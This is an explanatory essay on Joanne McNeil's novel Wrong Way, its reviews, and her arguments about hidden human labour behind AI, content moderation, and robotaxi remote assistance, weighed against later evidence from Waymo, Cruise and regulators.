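McNeil wrote science-fiction stories before she had a blog. In the late 2000s she struggled to publish them or to find other writers who shared her taste for the experimental science fiction of the 1970s, and she turned to essays instead. She began *Wrong Way* in summer 2018, within about a week of handing in the manuscript of *Lurking*, because she wanted to keep her habit of sitting at her desk for hours. By autumn 2019 she had a complete draft, which she says was "not very good, but it was the size of a novel".

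McNeil had planned to revise the novel in spring 2020, after the *Lurking* book tour, but the pandemic made her doubt her idea of the future. High rents are important in the book because they keep Teresa at her mother's. But that summer, with the students gone, a studio in Allston, a popular part of Boston, cost about $1,200 a month. McNeil no longer felt sure enough about 2028 to go on, and she set the manuscript aside for over a year. By early 2021, Boston's rents had risen again and she had regained her confidence.

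Writing a short story helped McNeil return to the novel. Evans, who was co-editing the science-fiction anthology *Terraform*, had asked her for one without knowing that she was already working on a novel. McNeil wrote the story in a weekend, using similar themes but a different character and setting, and could then face the 70,000-word draft she had been dreading. She cut about a third of it in two weeks. The second version focuses on Teresa instead of many characters. McNeil also removed much of herself from the book, because in the early drafts Teresa had reacted to AllOver much as a technology critic would.

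Several of the influences McNeil names bear directly on Teresa. Anna Burns's *Milkman*, which she was reading when she started the novel, encouraged her to give the third-person narration a strong voice. From Philip K. Dick she took the "working stiffs" who struggle to make ends meet in absurd worlds of advertising. Walter Tevis had written about robots and an alien before *The Queen's Gambit*, his novel about a female chess prodigy, and McNeil saw that he had kept the theme of alienation without using an alien. She tried to do the same with Teresa. She says J. G. Ballard was probably the strongest influence, especially for built places with a haunting past, and Render Falls, a technology campus in a defunct airport, is the kind of place he wrote about. She also mentions the feminist science fiction of Doris Lessing and Marge Piercy, and *They Shoot Horses, Don't They?*, Horace McCoy's 1935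 novel about a Depression-era dance marathon, which she reread while working on the book.

### What reviewers made of it

Most reviewers admired the book as social observation but disagreed about whether it succeeds as a story. Wessells made it his book of the year and praised its wit and its descriptions of beauty in ordinary things, which he felt kept a history of isolation from being bleak. Booklist liked the "nuanced, grounded approach" to a world only slightly different from the present one. The technology columnist Brian Merchant recommended it in the Los Angeles Times article *The 10 best tech books of 2023* (2023), as one of four novels in a "speculative fiction bonus round" outside the ten.

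The main reservations came from Kirkus Reviews (2023), whose critic found "strong, stinging social observation that doesn't entirely work as fiction". Readers don't learn why such an intelligent woman expects so little until more than halfway through, and the critic writes that by then her apathy has kept the story from gathering momentum. The explanation shows how class privilege helps other people get ahead at work. The Fiction Addiction found that some chapters dragged, asking at one point, "Is anything gonna happen?", but loved the ones about temping.

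Some of this criticism is about what McNeil set out to do. She was tired of heroines who must be number one, and she wanted the drama to come from "how difficult it is just to live an ordinary good life". Publishers Weekly responded to that and found "a warm beating heart" in the book. But the objection about timing still holds, because McNeil could have written a modest heroine without waiting half the novel to explain her modesty.

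The book's publicity is less divided. Next Chapter Booksellers' page for *Wrong Way* says the Los Angeles Times named it one of the best tech books of the year, and quotes Kirkus's description of it as a "sharply observed, extremely well-written novel". In the Kirkus review, those words come in the middle of the sentence about the novel's major flaw.

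## What has she said about AI and self-driving cars, and has it held up?

McNeil told the Los Angeles Public Library in 2023 that when anyone criticises AI, people in the field say the critic doesn't understand it. She replies that those who do understand it know how it fails, and that "the failures always come back to human labor". She reasons that developers who try to copy people's work will always need some of it, as training data or to cover for failures.

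Her point about training data holds for recent language and image models, which learned from text and pictures that people made. Her point about failures applies to some systems more than others. A system that seldom fails needs few people to cover for it, and if its mistakes have minor consequences, a company may not employ anyone to do so. How well her point fits a product therefore depends largely on how many workers it needs and how often they step in, which companies are often unwilling to disclose.

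She went further in her interview with Pioneer Works that year, saying that "every single application" of AI relies on an "AI underclass" and somehow exploits it. The podcast Tech Won't Save Us used the phrase in the title of an episode with her, *The Human Side of the AI Underclass*. To support her claim, she needs evidence about the workers' pay and conditions, as well as evidence that they exist.

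### A dancer in a robot costume

Two of McNeil's 2021 *Speculations* columns for *Filmmaker* are about how technology companies present workers and machines to the public. The April column opens with Amazon's promotional videos about its staff. In them, an employee called Janelle compares entering an Amazon warehouse to winning a golden ticket to the Chocolate Factory, and says her young son loves packages from "Mommy's work".

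The October column, on androids in film, opens with Elon Musk announcing a humanoid "Tesla Bot" that August. He appeared on stage with a dancer who was obviously wearing a robot costume, and assured the audience that the robot would eventually be real. Musk also called Tesla's cars "semi-sentient robots on wheels". McNeil took this as a way to disguise how little the cars could drive themselves. Tesla has since built working prototypes of the robot.

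Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an essay by a researcher who spent a year with a team developing robots, offers better evidence from inside a laboratory. After months of failures, the team's humanoid took the cap off a bottle, and the success became one second of a demonstration video. At a conference, a speaker asked his robot for a hug, and the audience applauded when it embraced him. A hidden operator with a headset was controlling every movement. In a robot race, four engineers worked around one machine, but the camera operator kept them out of the frame.

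All this supports McNeil's claim about hidden work, but the word "underclass" fits these workers less well because they are trained engineers. Some are junior and insecure, and one told the researcher he felt no control over whether his work would ever produce results. Still, their position is very different from that of someone paid by the hour to watch violent videos.

### Content moderators

McNeil makes her strongest case about exploitation in *What's Life Like for the Content Moderator?*, an August 2022 review in The Nation of Hanna Bervoets's novella *We Had to Remove This Post*. The novella's narrator, Kayleigh, used to moderate posts for a social media company. McNeil calls moderators "the most damned" of all the workers in the bad jobs that technology companies have created. She relies on Casey Newton's 2019 reporting for The Verge. Newton found that in Arizona the job paid $4 above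 the minimum wage, managers monitored bathroom breaks, and anyone whose accuracy score fell below 95 percent risked dismissal.

McNeil faults Bervoets for leaving money out of the novella. Kayleigh is a landlord who has moved on to a pleasant museum job, and her debts come from spoiling a girlfriend. McNeil asks why such a person would take moderation work at all. She would rather hear from moderators themselves, and points to Rita J. King, who wrote a *Village Voice* cover story in 2001 about filtering AOL's chat rooms from a call centre in Albuquerque. McNeil writes that nobody asks moderators what they want, and guesses that they want health insurance, mental health care, child care and better pay. But she also calls moderation "a job that shouldn't exist", and concludes that if Facebook cannot operate without torturing its workers, Facebook has to go.

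Reliable AI would also end the job of content moderation, though moderators would lose their wages, but McNeil did not expect AI to become that reliable. She told Pioneer Works in 2023 that it "probably never will be reliable enough" to remove material such as images of child exploitation as efficiently as needed, and that the risks for Facebook or Google are so large that the companies "will always have some humans doing this work".

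Companies have since automated much more content moderation. In August 2025, as TikTok put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk, it said that automated systems found and took down more than 85 percent of the posts it removed for breaking its rules. That figure doesn't measure how many posts the software missed or how many removals were mistakes. The same summer, the BBC reported that Meta had wrongly accused some Instagram users of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and had restored their accounts after journalists took up their cases.

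Software has long been good at recognising copies of known abuse images, but a new picture or an ambiguous message takes judgement. On the 2025 evidence, a platform can cut many moderators but still needs some, as McNeil predicted. Her "probably never" is much more likely to prove wrong, because AI models have improved enormously since 2023 and a company might accept the software's errors and drop its last moderators anyway.

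### Three ways to help a driverless car

On New Year's Day 2023, McNeil went to Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, to ride in driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. She describes the day in a newsletter, *Joanne's day riding Waymo Ones*. It rained, and a person drove the car on all four of her rides. The app had told her only that an "autonomous specialist" would accompany her. The first driver kept silent while a recorded voice greeted her by name. He told her the company was short-staffed over the holiday. Another driver, who said he usually worked remotely, guessed that the weather was the reason. A third said that none of the cars were driving themselves, and that the next day's rides would depend on how fast the puddles dried.

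McNeil could see her Waymo driver's hands on the wheel. She asked why the company did not just tell customers that people drive its cars in the rain, and why it seemed to have instructed the drivers to act as if they were invisible. By then she had already drafted her novel, whose heroine drives a car while hidden from its passengers.

Waymo's cars normally run with nobody in the driver's seat. People can still support them in three ways, each with its own weakness.

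- **Safety monitor.** Someone sits in the car, watches the road and is there in case something goes wrong. Tesla put monitors in the passenger seats when it launched its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention.
- **Remote driving.** A distant worker steers, accelerates and brakes. The Chinese company Baidu launched its robotaxis with remote operators who could take control. A poor or slow connection is dangerous here, because the worker sees the road late and the car responds late.
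- **Remote assistance.** The car meets something it cannot interpret, such as a blocked road or a construction worker waving his arms, and sends a request to a support centre. A worker looks at the scene and answers a question or marks points for the car to follow. The software can reject the advice, and it does all the steering and braking. A worker who misreads the scene can still mislead it.

In 2023 McNeil told Pioneer Works that remote workers "press buttons and take control of a car remotely when it gets stuck". This is only partly right for Waymo, whose remote workers press buttons but don't take control of the car. *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans*, a July 2025 Financial Times column carried by the Irish Times, describes Waymo's system as remote assistance.

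### Cruise and Waymo

When McNeil gave these interviews, Cruise, the robotaxi business of General Motors, was in the news. California ordered Cruise's driverless cars off the road a few days after she spoke to Pioneer Works. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for each car, and that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time.

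Both can be true. A car going 15 miles an hour covers five miles in 20 minutes, and 3 percent of that time is 36 seconds, enough for one short request. The figure of 1.5 workers covered all operations staff, so it does not mean that somebody was watching each car. McNeil told the Los Angeles Public Library that the story showed "heavy intervention". She was right that people stepped in often, but they may not have done much of the driving.

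In her main essay on Waymo, *Waymo Money, Waymo Problems* (New York Review of Architecture, October 2025), McNeil accuses the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, of contradicting Waymo's own paperwork. Mawakana had told a New York Times podcast, "We do not do remote driving," and said that the onboard software did everything. But in a 2025 filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo said its remote staff "are able to remotely move" its vehicles if the software fails.

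Waymo gave a fuller answer in a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey. The company said that staff could move a stopped car in rare circumstances but had never done so on American roads, according to a Reuters report carried by Interaksyon, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). If that is correct, the filing describes what Waymo's staff can do and Mawakana described what they do, so "contradict" is too strong. McNeil is right that Mawakana's answer was misleading, because a listener would not guess that people advise the cars at all.

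Senator Markey began investigating seven companies' use of remote assistance on February 3, 2026. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the Senate Commerce Committee under Markey's questioning that some of the company's remote assistants work in the Philippines. Markey's office later reported that no other major operator uses assistants overseas, and argued that distance adds risks to safety, security and privacy. Markey planned a bill to set standards for where assistants work, their qualifications and the delay allowed between them and the car.

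Waymo had already disclosed the offshoring seven months earlier, when it told the Financial Times that its assistants worked for Cognizant, an IT company, in Arizona, Michigan and "an offshore location". It would not say how many assistants there were. McNeil had described something close to this in 2023, with contractors in distant offices whom passengers never hear about. Whether the assistants are an underclass depends on what Cognizant pays them and how it treats them, which neither Waymo's answers to the newspaper nor Peña's disclosure established.

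Waymo also depends on workers whom McNeil did not mention. Its cars cannot close their own doors, so a car is stuck if a passenger leaves one open. In early 2026 the company was testing a scheme in Atlanta that alerts nearby drivers for the food-delivery company DoorDash when a door needs closing. In Los Angeles, workers on Honk, an app for tow-truck drivers, have earned up to $24 for shutting a door. Many Waymos needed towing after a power cut in San Francisco, and a tow can pay up to $80, according to Fortune (2026). Euronews (2026) reported that Waymo expects to fit future cars with automatic doors. That will end the door jobs.

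### Delivery robots in Echo Park

McNeil gives more credit to Coco Robotics, whose pink delivery robots she followed around her Los Angeles neighbourhood. Coco says openly that people pilot its robots, and it likes to hire people who play video games like *Mario Kart*. Fauxtomation is therefore a choice, because a company can rely on remote workers and admit it. One evening she watched a robot roll into the soil around a street tree and have trouble getting back onto the pavement. She felt sorry for it, then realised that her sympathy was for its operator, in "maybe Finland, maybe the Philippines".

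Coco's co-founder Zach Rash told her that the robots help get cars off the road. She finds this unconvincing because the founder of Bird, a scooter company that later went bankrupt, used to talk the same way while his scooters cluttered the pavements. She made a similar case that month on The Nation's podcast episode *Silicon Valley Doesn’t Know What Makes a Good City* (2025).

In the essay she also discusses Alex Rivera's film *Sleep Dealer* (2008), in which workers in Tijuana remotely operate robots in the United States. A character says the United States gets "all the work without the workers". Rivera told McNeil that companies have gone further than he imagined, because they record what remote workers do to train software to replace them. That weakens McNeil's claim that AI will always need people to cover its failures. If the training works as the companies hope, operators will have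 fewer failures to handle each year.

McNeil's argument is weaker when she connects the robots to the immigration raids of summer 2025. She calls the robots a symbol of a city "being cleansed of its immigrants, its working class". The robots and the raids did arrive in Echo Park at about the same time, but she offers little evidence that they were closely connected. A gig driver from a farming region told her that agricultural companies had kept quiet about the raids because they expected to automate the work, but this is one driver's interpretation of the companies' motives.

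### Whether human help makes the cars less safe

McNeil also thinks the remote workers should not reassure passengers. HOLO's *Joanne McNeil Reminds Us Driverless Cars Are Not So Driverless* (2023) quotes her from a 2023 interview: "Does that make anyone feel safe? I certainly don't." She suggests that if a car needs help so often, it is not ready for streets with children on them.

California's regulator drew the opposite conclusion when it approved Waymo's expansion to San Jose in May 2025, partly because human involvement reduced the risk. The Financial Times column also argues that companies deserve credit for keeping people involved, provided they explain what those people do. A car that requests help when its system is uncertain is safer than one that proceeds on a guess. The greater danger is a car whose system misjudges a situation with high confidence, because it won't request help.

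How often people intervene therefore doesn't show whether the cars are safe. Crash rates are better evidence, and they already include any good or harm the remote workers do. Waymo regularly publishes comparisons with human drivers, which have found that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes.

In her 2025 essay, McNeil called Waymo's accident data "skewed" because human drivers face all kinds of weather and obstacles, while Waymo's cars kept off freeways and stayed in districts the company had chosen. This is a good objection to any comparison with the average driver. Waymo partly answers it by trying to compare its cars with people driving in the same cities, but the company does the analysis itself, and the results depend a good deal on how well it matches the roads and conditions. The published evidence for city streets is against her view that the cars are unsafe.

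The question of freeways is less settled. Waymo began driving on them after her essay, and on November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from them. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Construction zones are a standard example of a scene that is hard for software to interpret.

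Her low opinion of what the cars could do has dated fastest. In 2023 she told Pioneer Works that Waymo's cars kept to small areas and "do not go out in the rain", and that on first seeing them she had thought, "that's all you can do?" The company's first zone near Phoenix covered about 50 square miles. That zone had grown to 315 square miles by early 2026, when Axios counted ten cities with the service, and by November Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo has opened to everyone in Miami and Orlando, which both get more rain than Boston and where a taxi service that stopped for every shower would be of little use. McNeil had written in her newsletter that she did not expect the cars in Boston "anytime soon", but she was thinking of its 48 inches of snow as well as its rain, and the Florida service doesn't show whether the cars can handle snow.

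None of this counts against what she says about labour. Waymo could have an excellent safety record and still underpay the people who advise its cars, and paying them well would not make the cars safer on the freeway.

### Regulation, and who should criticise the industry

McNeil wants governments to act on the size of technology companies. She told Pioneer Works that she did not expect Meta to fade without antitrust action or rules strict enough to make targeted advertising "basically impossible". She also worried about public "nonchalance" over how companies train generative AI. Her main question about driverless cars is who takes the blame when one breaks the law or hits something. Waymo had partly answered this, telling the Financial Times that it would be responsible for whatever liability the law imposed on it after a collision. McNeil does not take a position on catastrophic risk from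 AI or on a particular AI bill in any of these interviews and essays.

She has also argued that the best critics come from outside the industry. In Nieman Lab's *The end of the Silicon Valley insider–critic*, she recalls that readers around 2011 often depended on blogs by people who worked in it, some of whom became well-known critics. She asks why anyone should listen to those who rode Google's private staff buses in 2013, when other people were already protesting against the buses in the street. She is equally critical of Frances Haugen, who took internal documents from Facebook to the press in 2021, and mocks a "Silicon Valley whistleblower-to-Aspen Ideas Festival pipeline". She writes that the "real experts" are the reporters and commentators who have never taken the industry's money.

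A critic's independence is a good reason to trust her judgement, but outsiders can have trouble finding out what happens inside a company. Waymo did not reply when McNeil asked it to comment on its remote workers for her 2025 essay. The Times got its figure for Cruise's interventions from two people familiar with the company's operations. Only a senator's questions established that some of Waymo's assistants were in the Philippines.
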